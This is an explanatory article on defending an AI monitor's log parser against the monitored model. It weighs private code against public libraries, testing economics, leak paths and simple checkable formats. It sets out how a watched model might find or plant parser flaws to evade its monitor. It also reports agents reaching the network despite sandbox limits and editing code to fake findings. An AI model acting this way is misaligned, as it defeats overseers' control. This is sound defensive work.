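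Few users needed this decoder, also. Apple's messaging service passed incoming images to several libraries to identify their format, which let strangers reach code for an obscure compression method. A monitor that accepts a single format and never guesses a file's type doesn't expose extra decoders this way.

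## Does keeping code secret make it safer in theory?

In theory, secrecy makes code safer only if it hinders attackers more than it hinders the people who find and fix flaws. With most software it hinders both, and the two effects can cancel out. A private parser behind a one-way link is unusual because its builder can test it using the source code, while the monitored model has no copy and gets no replies. This advantage may not make up for the much greater testing that a popular library has had.

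### What Kerckhoffs's principle requires

People who distrust secret code often cite the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six principles for military ciphers in 1883. The second is that a cipher must remain secure even if an enemy steals its design, so only the key has to stay secret.

A designer can follow the principle without publishing any code, by assuming that the watched model already has the parser's source and testing the parser as thoroughly as that would require. Keeping the source private can still help, because most parsers probably have a few unknown flaws, and an attacker who can read the code will find them sooner. But the principle rules out relying on secrecy, for instance by skipping tests because nobody outside the company will ever see the code.

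*Security by Obscurity*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. Users can have different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage. A defender can also calculate how hard a random key is to guess. A 128-bit key, for example, has more than 300 trillion trillion trillion possible values. A private parser has neither advantage. If it leaks, the company has to write and test a new one, and nobody can calculate how many guesses the monitored model would need to find a flaw in it.

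### Why hiding the code may change nothing

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the computer scientist Ross Anderson used the theory of software reliability to argue that hiding code helps or harms attackers and defenders equally.

Suppose a program has one flaw that a random test triggers one time in 10, another one time in 100, another one time in 1,000, and so on. Developers fix each flaw as soon as a test triggers it. After 10,000 tests, the first three flaws are almost certainly gone. The one-in-10,000 flaw has a 37 percent chance of surviving, and most of the rarer ones are still there. The next test has about one chance in 21,000 of finding a flaw. After 100,000 tests, that chance falls to about one in 210,000. Ten times as much testing makes the program ten times as reliable, because the remaining flaws are rarer.

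More generally, if a random test triggers a flaw with probability *p*, the flaw survives *t* tests with probability e^(−*pt*). It therefore adds *p* × e^(−*pt*) to the chance that the next test finds something. This contribution is largest when *p* is 1 ÷ *t*, and even then it is only 0.37 ÷ *t*. So a program that started with *N* flaws can't have a failure chance above 0.37*N* ÷ *t*. Anderson and two colleagues had shown earlier that large programs should follow the same pattern over a wide range of *t*:

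chance that the next test finds a flaw ≈ *K* ÷ *t*

*K* is a constant that is higher for code that was worse to begin with. In the example above it is a little under 0.5.

Now suppose that working without the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the testers had the source and the attacker doesn't, each of the attacker's tests succeeds with probability *K* ÷ (λ*t*), so secrecy has made the program λ times safer. But if the testers also worked without the source, their *t* tests did only as much good as *t* ÷ λ tests with it. The program then has more flaws left, and the attacker's chance is:

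(1 ÷ λ) × *K* ÷ (*t* ÷ λ) = *K* ÷ *t*

The λ cancels out. If λ is 5, for example, a million tests without the source are as effective as 200,000 tests with it. An attacker with the source would then succeed with probability *K* ÷ 200,000 per test. An attacker without it is a fifth as effective, so their probability is *K* ÷ 1,000,000, the same as if everyone had always had the source.

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* uses a comparison to auctions to answer people who took this to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. Economists have proved that every sensible type of auction raises the same amount of money under ideal conditions, yet small differences in the rules greatly changed how much European governments earned from selling mobile phone frequencies. Such theorems are useful because they show which departures from the ideal to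 look for.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson lists the assumptions: the program has enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws are independent of each other, testers find them at random, and developers fix each one immediately. Each assumption can fail, and most do for a monitor's parser.

A short private parser may contain only one or two flaws, or none. *K* ÷ *t* then describes the average of the many parsers a team might have written, and is a poor guide to the one it did write. Having few flaws is an advantage in itself, because a large number of rare flaws helps attackers. In Anderson's extreme case, a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one, but a defender who tests for a million hours has only about one chance in 1,000 of having found that same flaw.

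Flaws are not always independent either. Banks protect cash machine PINs with special processors, and for many years few people outside the payment industry knew or cared how these processors worked. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Something similar could happen to a private parser if its author made the same mistake in the code for every field, because an attacker who found one case could probably guess the rest.

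The assumption of random testing fails most visibly. Anderson notes that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, yet a second person may quickly find several bugs. AI systems likewise found bugs quickly in heavily fuzzed software in 2026. A trillion fuzzing runs are therefore good evidence that code is safe from attackers who work like fuzzers, but weaker evidence that it is safe from a model that reads the code.

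Popularity is also an unreliable measure of testing. When Anderson wrote, Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, so the model predicted that Windows would be 10 to 20 times as reliable, but both had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson inferred that Linux had made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. Vendors also don't always repair bugs promptly. IBM at one time fixed a mainframe bug only when customers reported it for the eighth time.

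For a monitor, though, the most important departure is that the builder has the source and the attacker doesn't. Anderson considered a version of this in which companies test a product first with their own staff, who have the source, and then with outside volunteers, who don't, as they often do. There may be tens of thousands of volunteers, so even if λ were 100, their testing would soon outweigh the staff's, and the symmetry would return. A monitor's private parser has no outside volunteers, so all its testing can be done with the source, and the builder keeps the full factor of λ.

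That factor may be small. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems, while a popular library may have had 1,000 times as many tests as a private parser. If secrecy only made each attempt three to five times harder, the library would easily be safer. For the private parser to be safer, secrecy must also prevent the attacker from making many attempts.

### A break-even calculation

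Anderson's model can show how few attempts the attacker would need to have. Anderson did not apply it to monitors, and the numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the comparison.

Someone who runs *T* further tests on a program that has already had *t* tests should expect to find this many new flaws:

expected new flaws = *K* × ln(1 + *T* ÷ *t*)

The formula adds up *K* ÷ *t* over all the further tests. When *T* is much smaller than *t*, the result is close to *K* × *T* ÷ *t*.

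Suppose a library has had a trillion tests (10^12), and the watched model has a copy and runs another billion (10^9) on it. The expected number of new flaws the model finds is *K* × ln(1.001), or about 0.001*K*. If *K* is 10, it has about a 1 percent chance of finding one.

The private parser has had only a billion tests, but the model can't practice on it before sending its ten live messages. The model knows most of the format and the mistakes that programmers tend to make, so suppose that each message is worth *g* random tests. The model should then expect to find about *K* × *g* ÷ 100 million flaws. If both parsers have the same *K*, the private parser is safer when *g* is below 100,000, and the library is safer when *g* is above that.

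The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Flaws the model expects to find in the library | Break-even value of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001*K* | 100,000 |
| The private parser has had only 10 million tests | 0.001*K* | 1,000 |
| The model can send 10,000 live messages | 0.001*K* | 100 |
| The private parser's *K* is a tenth of the library's | 0.001*K* | 1 million |
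| Reading the source makes each rehearsal test worth 100 | 0.095*K* | 10 million |
| The library has had only 2 billion tests | 0.41*K* | 50 million |

A higher break-even value is better for the private parser, since the model has to guess better to make up the difference. In the second row, a builder who tested too little loses most of the benefit of secrecy. The fourth row might describe a parser much shorter than the library, although new code tends to have more flaws per line.

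The row about reading the source describes a library that only fuzzers have tested. If the library's defenders have already had similar AI models read the code, their past work also counts for 100 times as much, and the break-even value returns to 100,000. This is Anderson's cancellation again. The attacker gains only from a method that the defenders haven't yet used.

The last row shows why a builder shouldn't assume that a library has had a trillion tests just because it is famous. At 1,000 tests a second, one machine would take about 32 years to run that many. At the same speed, the ten-minute daily sessions that OSS-Fuzz runs by default would produce only about 2 billion tests in nine years, though some libraries have had far more testing than that.

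Nobody knows the true value of *g*, and it could be enormous for some flaws. Suppose a parser fails only when a 32-bit number in the record is exactly 2,147,483,648, the first value too large for a common type of integer. A random number has one chance in about 4.3 billion of matching it, but an attacker who tries well-known limits might send it in the first message, which would then be as effective as billions of random tests. But if the builder has also tested the well-known limits, they will have found the flaw already, and the attacker will gain almost nothing by sending that message. So *g* measures how much better the model's guesses are than the builder's own tests. If the builder has used a model of similar ability to attack the parser, *g* is probably much lower.

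The number of live messages is also uncertain, because a company may run thousands of copies of a model, and each copy could send a few. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) analyses attackers creative enough to make every attempt different, and finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can compensate for exponential increases in independent attempts. For example, if a second barrier stopped 99 percent of the attacks that got past the parser, whatever the parser's flaw, it would offset a hundredfold increase in messages.

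### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the private parser stays private. If it leaks, the model can rehearse on it as well, and a billion rehearsal tests on a parser that has had a billion tests should find *K* × ln 2, or about 0.69*K*, flaws. If *K* is the same for both parsers, that is almost 700 times as many as in the library, so a leak probability of only about 0.14 percent cancels the private parser's advantage, even if the model's blind guesses find no flaws. If reading the source makes each rehearsal test as effective as 100 tests, for both parsers, the figure rises to about 2 percent. A company whose coding agents have access to most of its files may find it hard to guarantee that the probability of a leak is below either figure.

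This is a numerical version of Kerckhoffs's principle. If the builder ran a trillion tests on the private parser, a leak would do little harm, because the model would find only 0.001*K* flaws on average by rehearsing, the same as in the library.

The model also treats every flaw as one event, although a takeover requires turning the flaw into a working attack, which is much harder without rehearsal. The calculation therefore probably favors the library too much for takeovers. It is more accurate for crashes. For misreadings it could be wrong in either direction, because the usual tests don't detect them, so the number of past tests means very little for either parser.

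Finally, *K* is unknown for both parsers. A team could estimate it for its own parser by recording how many flaws testing finds as the number of tests grows. Testing should find about 2.3*K* more flaws with each tenfold increase in the number of tests. The estimate would be rough if testing found only a few flaws.

### Who bothers to look for flaws?

Anderson's theorem takes the amount of testing as given. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) consider how secrecy affects who chooses to examine a system. They conclude that secrecy drives away more of the helpful people than the harmful ones.

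The model is a game whose players are hackers, or "hats". Good hats report the flaws they find, and bad hats exploit or sell them. Each player has a level of skill and a level of motivation, meaning how much finding a flaw would be worth to them. Good and bad hats have the same range of skill, but bad hats tend to have higher motivation because criminals and spyware companies pay far more for flaws than bug bounties do.

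Each player chooses one system to examine, or none. Examining an open system is free, while examining a closed one has a cost, which might be the work of taking compiled code apart or the risk of a lawsuit. When several players examine the same system, skill affects who finds a flaw first:

a player's chance of being first = that player's weight ÷ the total weight of everyone examining the system

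A player's weight rises with skill. If three players have weights of 3, 1 and 1, the most skilled comes first 60 percent of the time. Each player is less likely to come first in a crowded system, so some will pay to examine a closed system where they have fewer rivals.

The hats who examine closed code despite the cost are disproportionately bad. Suppose there are 100 hats of equal skill, 20 of them bad. In one of Park and Park's numerical settings, a find is worth 2 units on average to a bad hat and 1 unit to a good hat, and large values are rarer than small ones. If the cost deters every hat who values a find at less than 2 units, about 7 bad hats and 11 good hats examine the closed system. The other 13 bad hats and 69 good hats examine the open one. A bad hat then finds the first flaw about 40 percent of the time in the closed system and about 15 percent of the time in the open one. Economists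 call it adverse selection when a cost that falls on everyone leaves a worse mix of people than before.

Theorem 2, the main result, extends this to many systems with different values and costs. It concerns equilibria, where no player could do better by changing only their own choice. If anyone examines closed systems, bad hats' share of the value found is larger than their share of the population in those systems and smaller in open ones. If there are also enough players, and bad hats are sufficiently overrepresented among the most highly motivated, then good hats are more likely to be first in any open system than in any closed one, and the reverse is true for bad hats.

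If a fifth of the hats are bad, Park and Park calculate that between 6 and 4,303 players are enough for the result to hold, depending on the other settings. The high figure applies when examining a closed system is costly, skill matters a lot, and good and bad hats have almost the same motivation. These are cautious upper limits, so the true numbers may be much lower. The proof also assumes that at least some good hats can examine open systems at no cost. If every player had a small cost, the result might fail with a very large number of players, though Park and Park expect it to hold in practice.

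*Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011), an earlier attempt to treat secrecy as a game, examines whether a system that an attacker keeps probing could become more secure by learning the attacker's methods and adapting to them. That fits a monitor quite well, since every failed attack over a one-way link gives the company a sample to study and gives the model no information.

### Does this apply to a private parser?

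Park and Park's argument doesn't carry over well to a monitor, mainly because secrecy doesn't hinder the company's testers and the watched model equally. In their game, examining a closed system has the same cost for good and bad hats. A company gives its own testers the source code and a salary, so secrecy doesn't burden them, while the watched model can't get a copy at all if the secret holds. If all 80 good hats in the example could examine the closed system at no cost, and the cost still kept out most of the bad ones, the selection would favour the defender.

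The other assumptions fit poorly too. A private parser might have only five testers and one main attacker, rather than a large population. A model that wants to escape its monitor also has only one target, however hard that target is to attack, so it doesn't choose among many systems by comparing their rewards.

The argument does show that a company with a secret parser gives up the free scrutiny a popular library gets from volunteers, so it has to pay for all the scrutiny its code gets. Adverse selection also becomes a serious problem if the code leaks, because the people and models that studied it would mostly be those who wanted to attack it. Hardly any outsiders would have a reason to look for flaws to report in one company's leaked parser, and some might fear legal trouble.

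Park and Park discuss AI only briefly and leave a full model of its effects to future work. They expect the number of hats to grow because AI tools have made flaws easier to find. Developers are struggling to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, which may discourage good hats from reporting them. AI may also make flaws cheaper to exploit, which would raise the rewards for bad hats, although a larger supply of flaws might lower the price they sell for. Park and Park argue that fewer rewards for good hats or greater rewards for bad ones would strengthen their case against secrecy.

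AI could also weaken their case by making closed systems easier to examine, because the effect depends on how hard they are to examine. For a monitor, it probably matters more that a company can now use AI models for much of the testing that volunteers do for a library. These AI testers don't choose their targets by reward, though they may share blind spots with the model they are testing against.

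### Few tries and little learning

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to explain why computer scientists and soldiers disagree about secrecy. Computer scientists like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a famous wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's 2004 article, which asks how much disclosure would help the attackers and how much it would help the defenders. This gives four cases:

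| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A popular library is close to the open-source case, because many people use it and all of them benefit when someone reports a flaw. A private parser for one monitor is closer to the military case. Disclosing its code would let the watched model practise evading it, while the only defender who needs the fixes already has the code. Swire concluded that secrecy tends to work in military settings partly because a commander can make sure the right people put a better defence in place. A company with a single monitor can do the same.

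How much secrecy helps also depends on what Swire called the uniqueness of an attack, meaning how close it is to a first attempt. On Full Disclosure, a mailing list about security flaws, Swire wrote that computer security differs from physical security in three ways: attackers make many attempts, learn from each one, and share what they learn. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), illustrates this with a pit covered by leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but anyone who sees the fall will walk around it next time. Similarly, attackers can easily test firewalls and popular software thousands of times and publish what works.

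The draft treats surveillance as an exception. An intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it, so repeated attacks don't reveal the secret. Swire therefore thought that openness might suit firewalls and packaged software but not intrusion detection systems or wiretaps, at least on security grounds. The same reasoning applies to an AI monitor behind a one-way link.

A hidden camera does its job better because nobody knows about it, but secrecy doesn't make a flawed parser work any better. It does make the parser harder to attack, though an attacker could still hit the flaw by accident.

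Swire's three factors lead to different conclusions for the two kinds of monitor parser. With a private parser, the model can send many messages, but it learns almost nothing from each one, and its copies have no results to share. With a public library, these limits matter little, because the model can study the library elsewhere. The security researcher Dave Aitel made this objection to Swire's article in *Security & Obscurity* (2004). He argued that attacking a program normally means studying a copy on one's own machine, where a researcher can run it as often as necessary and reset it after every failure. Swire replied that an attacker can't always do this, such as when the software runs only on someone else's system. Aitel's objection holds for a model with a copy of the library, and Swire's reply holds for a private parser on the company's own server.

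The weakest point in applying Swire's model is estimating how much the attacker learns. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, warned that this is hard and that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it is often hard. Small signals can make the attacker's guessing much easier, as with the clicking combination lock, so the builder should count a pause or an ended session as a reply.

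## Can a private parser be tested well and still stay unknown to the model?

A company can now test a small private parser about as heavily as the public tests a popular library, and the computing might cost around $10,000. Keeping the code unknown to the monitored model is harder, because the cheapest strong reviewers are AI models, and AI agents now write most of the code at the companies that would run such a monitor.

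### Fuzzing without a community

OSS-Fuzz serves open-source projects, so a company with a private parser has to fuzz it on its own machines. The fuzzers are free. A thousand processor cores, each running 1,000 tests a second, would take less than 12 days to match the trillion past tests assumed for the popular library in the break-even example. At an assumed price of four cents per core-hour, that would cost about $11,000.

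Writing good fuzzing harnesses used to take more skilled labor than most companies would put into one small program. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how that has changed. The security company asked an OpenAI model to look for one dangerous class of bug in zlib, a widely used compression library, without telling it how. The model concluded that people had already read the source too thoroughly for another reading to find much, so it built a fuzzing campaign instead. In a day it wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points, used the library's own edge-case tests as seeds, and compiled versions with unusual settings to reach code that the normal build leaves out. Trail of Bits thought this would have taken a skilled researcher weeks.

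OSS-Fuzz already covered zlib, but the model still found several bugs. The model's most successful harness created conditions that occur only when the operating system can't accept data as fast as the library sends it. Similar harnesses might also catch flaws that depend on how data arrives, like the one in Cloudflare's HTML parser.

AI-written harnesses still need checking. FuzzingBrain (2026) generated 472 harnesses in two weeks for Chromium and the libraries it uses, and reported 30 vulnerabilities, 16 of which the developers had acknowledged by the end of April. It also audited 586 harnesses already used by OSS-Fuzz projects and proposed 53 repairs. The repaired harnesses exposed two real bugs. A simple check is to put a few known flaws into a copy of the parser and see whether the fuzzer finds them.

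### Reviewing the code with AI

In October 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) released a free guide, *Finding and Fixing Software Vulnerabilities Using AI*. It divides the work into four parts: deciding on an approach, preparing, finding and fixing flaws, and preventing new ones.

The advice on the first part is to start simply, with a short prompt to a reasonably good model and a hint about where to look. This can work surprisingly well, so there is no need to wait for the best model.

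Preparation includes a sandbox for the reviewing agent and a threat model, which describes who might attack the program and which inputs they control. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (May 2026) explains that a poor understanding of what a program trusts is the most common cause of false alarms. One team's developers dismissed 40 percent of the findings as false alarms because they didn't fit the project's threat model, even though the bugs were real and the agent had shown how to exploit them.

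The threat model for a monitor's parser can be short. It should state that every byte of a record may be hostile, including the keys and lengths, because the watched model may have broken into its harness. It should also state that a misreading counts as a vulnerability even if nothing crashes, because a reviewer may otherwise ignore misreadings. For example, *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a review system that traces hostile input to dangerous operations but excludes inconsistencies in how programs parse protocols.

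In the third part, OpenSSF recommends separating the step that looks for flaws from the step that confirms them, since an agent that does both often dismisses real ones. Among teams that Anthropic worked with, adding a second agent to try to disprove each finding roughly halved the number of unexploitable findings. When that agent also had to build a working demonstration, false alarms fell to nearly zero. Results vary from run to run, so OpenSSF suggests repeating the search with several approaches until nothing useful turns up. People should review every AI-written patch, because such patches often fix only the symptom or break something nearby.

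The last part, prevention, includes turning each fixed flaw into a permanent test and reviewing every later change.

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system of this kind that the company ran on its own code. Several agents first study a project and write down how an attacker might approach it. Others each look for one class of flaw and can compile and run pieces of the program. In one case an agent compiled a thirty-line parsing loop and showed that it was reading from the wrong part of memory. Each confirmed finding must include a test that demonstrates the flaw on unmodified source code. Cloudflare added this rule because agents would otherwise edit the code to make their attack work and then report the bug they had created. A different AI model then judges whether the flaw matters in production.

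By June 2026 the system had produced 20,799 candidates, and 12,057 of them passed the first validation. Findings from another tool brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were minor or filed against the wrong project, which left 7,245 for its engineers to act on.

Its benchmark gives a rough flaw rate for company code, a figure that is hard to find elsewhere. In a typical project of about 30,000 lines, one pass finds about 80 distinct bugs, around 10 of them serious or exploitable, and drafts patches for all of them in about 14 hours. That is about 2.7 bugs per thousand lines, 0.33 of them serious, so a 1,000-line parser of similar quality would have a little under a 30 percent chance of containing at least one serious bug. The true rate is probably higher, since Cloudflare found that a single run of an early version caught only about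 half of the bugs that repeated runs did.

Cloudflare doesn't give a price, but Korda and Evron report spending $1,461.25 to review eight open-source projects. Their system found 190 likely vulnerabilities and automatically reproduced 144 of them. OpenSSL cost the most, at $442.66. The system narrowed OpenSSL's 15,232 functions to the 390 that outside input can reach, and found three likely vulnerabilities, one of which it reproduced. The cheapest project had 999 functions and cost $6.37. A private parser might have a few dozen functions, so even many repeated reviews should cost much less than the fuzzing.

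### What outside testers still add

A company that reviews its own code can't tell how much it has missed. Cloudflare declines to estimate this, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real program, and its repeated runs keep finding new ones. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that an attacker with a stronger model, more computing power or a better idea of where to look may find flaws the defender missed. Code that withstands today's models may also fail against next year's or against unreleased ones.

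This objection is especially serious for a monitor because the model it watches may be the company's newest and strongest. A review by last year's model may miss flaws that the newer model could find. The company should therefore repeat the review with each new generation of models, ideally before deploying the one that the monitor will watch.

Outsiders help mainly by looking for bugs in different ways. AISLE found flaws in curl after two leading companies' tools had stopped reporting any, and Cloudflare found that different models turned up different shares of the bugs in the same code. A company can get part of this benefit by using models from several developers, or by hiring a security firm under a confidentiality agreement. A public library also has users who accidentally send it strange input. A monitor's builder can imitate them by replaying old telemetry, though only a small part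 of it is likely to be strange enough to expose bugs.

### Three ways for a model to see the code

Every additional reviewer makes the parser less secret, but the cost depends on what happens to the code afterwards.

Letting a model read the parser in a single session is the least harmful case, because reading doesn't change the model's weights and it retains nothing afterwards unless the product saves notes between sessions. The main danger is that the reviewing agent sends or stores something outside the sandbox. One team that Anthropic worked with told its model it had no network access, but the model discovered that it could download files from GitHub. Another team's agent replied to a GitHub issue during a scan. Anthropic considers neither action malicious. It advises cutting off the network once the sandbox is ready and allowing traffic only to the service that runs the model. If another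 company runs that service, the builder also needs to know how long that company keeps the text and whether it trains models on it.

Even the watched model could review the parser this way. The copy doing the review might hide a flaw it finds, but with a private parser it would gain little, since other copies haven't seen the code and the reviewer can't tell them about it. Letting the model edit the parser is riskier because it could, in principle, add a flaw that other copies would think to try, such as a special response to a well-known number. A different model or a person should write the fixes.

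The second case is more lasting. A review produces a transcript with the source code, a list of its flaws and often a working attack on each one. If the transcript enters a later model's training data, that model may retain some of this without opening the parser's files. Companies have good reason to train on such material. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes how Google adapted the weights of a Gemini model using its internal engineering data. In a blind test with more than 29,000 Google developers, developers needed fewer rounds of conversation with the adapted model and accepted more of its code. An AI company could easily include its monitoring code in such a dataset by accident.

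The third case is a parser in a repository where AI agents work, since they can open the file and practice on a copy. AI companies now rely on such agents for most of their programming. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) cites the company's stock-market prospectus, which puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90 percent but doesn't define a contribution. Google said AI generated 75 percent of its new code in April, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

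A secret parser therefore needs its own repository, which the company's ordinary agents can't open. The team that maintains it would have to work without those agents or use a separate model in a sealed environment. This is practical for a thousand lines of stable code, but would be much harder for a whole monitoring system that changes every week.

### Guessing code that a related model wrote

Even if nobody shows the watched model any of the parser's code, it could predict some of the parser's mistakes if a related model wrote the code. Two models from the same family have probably learned similar habits.

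Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on web applications. They built a Feature-Security Table (FSTab), which links features a visitor can see, such as a login form or file upload, to flaws that a particular model tends to put in the hidden code behind them. The study covered 1,050 programs generated by six code-writing models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2.

To build the table, an attacker has the model write some applications and runs two ordinary scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, to find likely flaws in their code. The attacker then assigns each finding to one of 59 visible features and counts how often each kind of flaw occurs with each feature. The counts give an estimated probability:

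P(flaw given feature) = (findings of this flaw with this feature + 0.5) ÷ (all findings with this feature + 0.5 × number of kinds of flaw)

The added halves stop rare combinations from getting a probability of exactly zero. The table ranks flaws by how much more common they are with that feature than elsewhere, with a penalty for flaws that it has already listed for many other features:

score = ln(P(flaw given feature) ÷ P(flaw overall)) − ln(1 + 0.8 × number of times already listed)

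Suppose the scanners report 20 findings in login code, 12 of which are weak random numbers, and there are 28 kinds of flaw. The estimated probability is 12.5 ÷ 34, or about 37 percent. If weak random numbers make up 5 percent of findings overall, the first part of the score is ln(7.4), or about 2.0. If the table already lists this flaw for three other features, the penalty is about 1.2 and the score falls to 0.8.

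To attack a new application, the attacker notes its visible features and looks them up in the table. This worked well even when the researchers left the target's whole category, such as online shops, out of the table. The success rate was then between 57 and 85.67 percent, depending on the model and the scanner, and was highest for Claude 4.5 Opus with Semgrep.

A prediction counts as a success if the scanner reports at least one of the predicted flaws in the target, even if the table predicts eight kinds and the other seven don't appear. The test did not require exploiting the flaw. In a manual check, only 82 percent of CodeQL's findings and 74 percent of Semgrep's were real insecure patterns. For five of the six models, most individual predictions were also wrong.

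Still, the table did much better than chance. In one comparison using Semgrep, it succeeded on 72.5 percent of new programs, while the same number of random guesses succeeded on 20.3 percent. The table kept its advantage with the most common flaws excluded. Using the table for the wrong model lowered the share of actual findings it predicted by an average of 16.4 percentage points, but it remained useful, so concealing which model wrote the code probably gives limited protection.

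These results don't carry over directly to parsers. The web applications had an average of 8.6 visible features, each of them a clue, whereas a monitor's parser does only one task. Many of the flaws were also specific to websites and databases. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on parsers.

But a monitored model could adapt FSTab's method to parsers. It has most of the details of the record format, so it could write 20 parsers for it, fuzz them and note which mistakes recur. These parsers would give it practice targets resembling the private parser, though it would have no way to measure how closely. Around 20 sample applications were enough for FSTab, and the whole study cost $419.40. The attempt might be easy to notice, because the telemetry would show an agent writing parsers for its own logs.

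The builder can do the same thing first. If several models each write a few parsers for the format, the inputs that break those parsers are good tests for the real one. This should remove many of the flaws that the watched model could guess. It probably protects better than having a person write the parser, because people also make predictable mistakes with lengths and nesting.

### How a private parser becomes known

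Secrecy can end without anyone stealing the code. The table lists the likeliest ways and a response to each.

| How the code becomes known | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| The programmer reused public code, which the model may remember | Search public code for long matches and rewrite them, or test the parser as a public one |
| Staff paste it into an outside tool, or describe it after they leave | Keep the team small and give it an approved AI reviewer |
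| Design documents and work tickets describe it | Apply the same access rules to them as to the code |
| The code or a review transcript enters training data | Exclude both by default, and check each new model for signs of memory |
| A crash or incident report explains a flaw | Restrict the report until the team has fixed the flaw and installed the fix |

Internal documents are an easily overlooked way for a model to learn about a private parser. Cloudflare's system uses an agent that searches the company's wiki, tickets, configuration and code history to judge whether a bug matters in production. This access helps the agent do its job, but a coding agent with similar access could learn a lot about a parser even without permission to read its source.

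To check for leaks through training, the team can put a long, meaningless string in a comment in the code. If a new model can complete the string from its first half, the code or something that quotes it was in the training data. If the model can't, the code may still have been in the training data, because a model can learn how code works without memorizing a comment.

Some leaks leave no trace the company will notice. An employee's conversation about the parser produces no log entry, and a monitored model that has read the code may never reveal this in its output. Access logs can at least show which people and agents opened the files, so the team knows where to start looking if it suspects a leak.

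### Replacing a parser and patching a library

When someone finds a flaw in a public library, its developers normally write the fix, and the monitor's team only has to test and install it. Each update takes the team little work, but updates come repeatedly, and the team has to install them quickly because publishing a fix reveals the flaw. If the team finds a flaw in a private parser, it has to write the fix itself, but outsiders don't learn that the flaw existed. In Cloudflare's benchmark, the system drafts a patch in about five minutes, and the most serious fixes reach production within five days, including human review.

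If a private parser is exposed, patching it can't remove what the watched model has learned about it. Retraining a large model to remove that knowledge would be far more expensive than replacing a thousand lines of code.

AI has made the replacement cheap to write. The record format stays the same, so the team can reuse its seeds, harnesses and old tests, but another trillion fuzzing tests would cost about $11,000 more under the same assumptions. The new code will have new flaws, and it may repeat some of the old ones if the same model writes it. Switching parsers is also risky, as Cloudflare's 2017 leak began during a switch.

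How quickly the company must replace a leaked parser depends on how it tested the parser before the leak. If it tested the parser as if the model could read the code, the monitor can keep using the exposed version while the company prepares a new one. If it relied on secrecy and tested little, it has to either switch off the monitor or run it on code that the model may already be able to break.

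## Which designs depend on neither popularity nor secrecy?

Some designs can keep a parser safe even if the watched model has read every line of it and nobody else has ever used it. They start with a record format simple enough to check completely. The builder can then write the checking code in a memory-safe language or provide a mathematical proof for it, and run it where a failure does little damage. These measures can nearly eliminate takeovers and make crashes rare and visible. Misreadings are harder to rule out because they can come from a mistake in the format's description, which a proof won't catch.

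### Start with the format

Language-theoretic security is a school of computer security that treats a program's valid inputs as a language with a grammar. Wallach describes a parser's one job as accepting every message in the language and rejecting all others. On this view, many flaws exist because the language is too complicated for programmers to write parsers that do this reliably. The PDF standard is 984 pages long, and SafeDocs, a DARPA program on safer documents, found more than 100 ambiguities in it. In the worst case, an input can act as a program, as did the image file in the FORCEDENTRY attack, which contained a simulated computer.

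Simple languages also have a mathematical advantage. If a format has a finite number of possible records, a program can in principle always work out whether two parsers accept the same ones. No program can do this in every case for the wider class of grammars that allow unlimited nesting.

In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus turns the argument into practical rules. A program should finish checking a message, including how its fields relate to each other, before any other code uses it. Many programs mix checking with processing, so later code relies on data that hasn't been checked yet. A parser should also treat every departure from the format as fatal and never try to repair it, because attackers can exploit the repair. For example, if a program makes one pass through a file name and deletes every `../`, a sequence that leads out of a folder,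 an attacker can write `....//`. Deleting the `../` inside it leaves another `../`.

A telemetry record that follows these rules might always be exactly 1,024 bytes long:

| Bytes | Content | The checker accepts the record only if |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Record number | It is one more than the previous record's number |
| 9–16 | Time in milliseconds | It is no earlier than the previous record's time |
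| 17 | Kind of text | It is 1 (command), 2 (output) or 3 (message) |
| 18 | Whether the text continues in the next record | It is 0 or 1. After a 1, the next record has the same kind, and no text has more than 1,000 pieces |
| 19–1,024 | Text, then zeros | Every byte before the first zero is a printable ASCII character, every byte after it is zero, and every backslash starts a correct code |

The harness writes the backslash, and every byte outside plain English text, as a code made of a backslash and two hexadecimal digits. A line break becomes `\0a`, and a backslash becomes `\5c`. A code is correct only if its digits are lowercase and it stands for a byte that needs a code, so each character has only one spelling. A programmer could probably write the whole check in under 100 lines.

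This format makes several of the attacks described earlier impossible. It has no length fields to falsify, no keys to repeat and no lists to nest. The watched model can still write whatever it likes, but the harness encodes the text before it reaches the checker, so odd text can't cause a rejection. Any rejection should therefore raise an alarm, because it means that the harness has a bug, something damaged the data on the way, or someone has taken over the harness.
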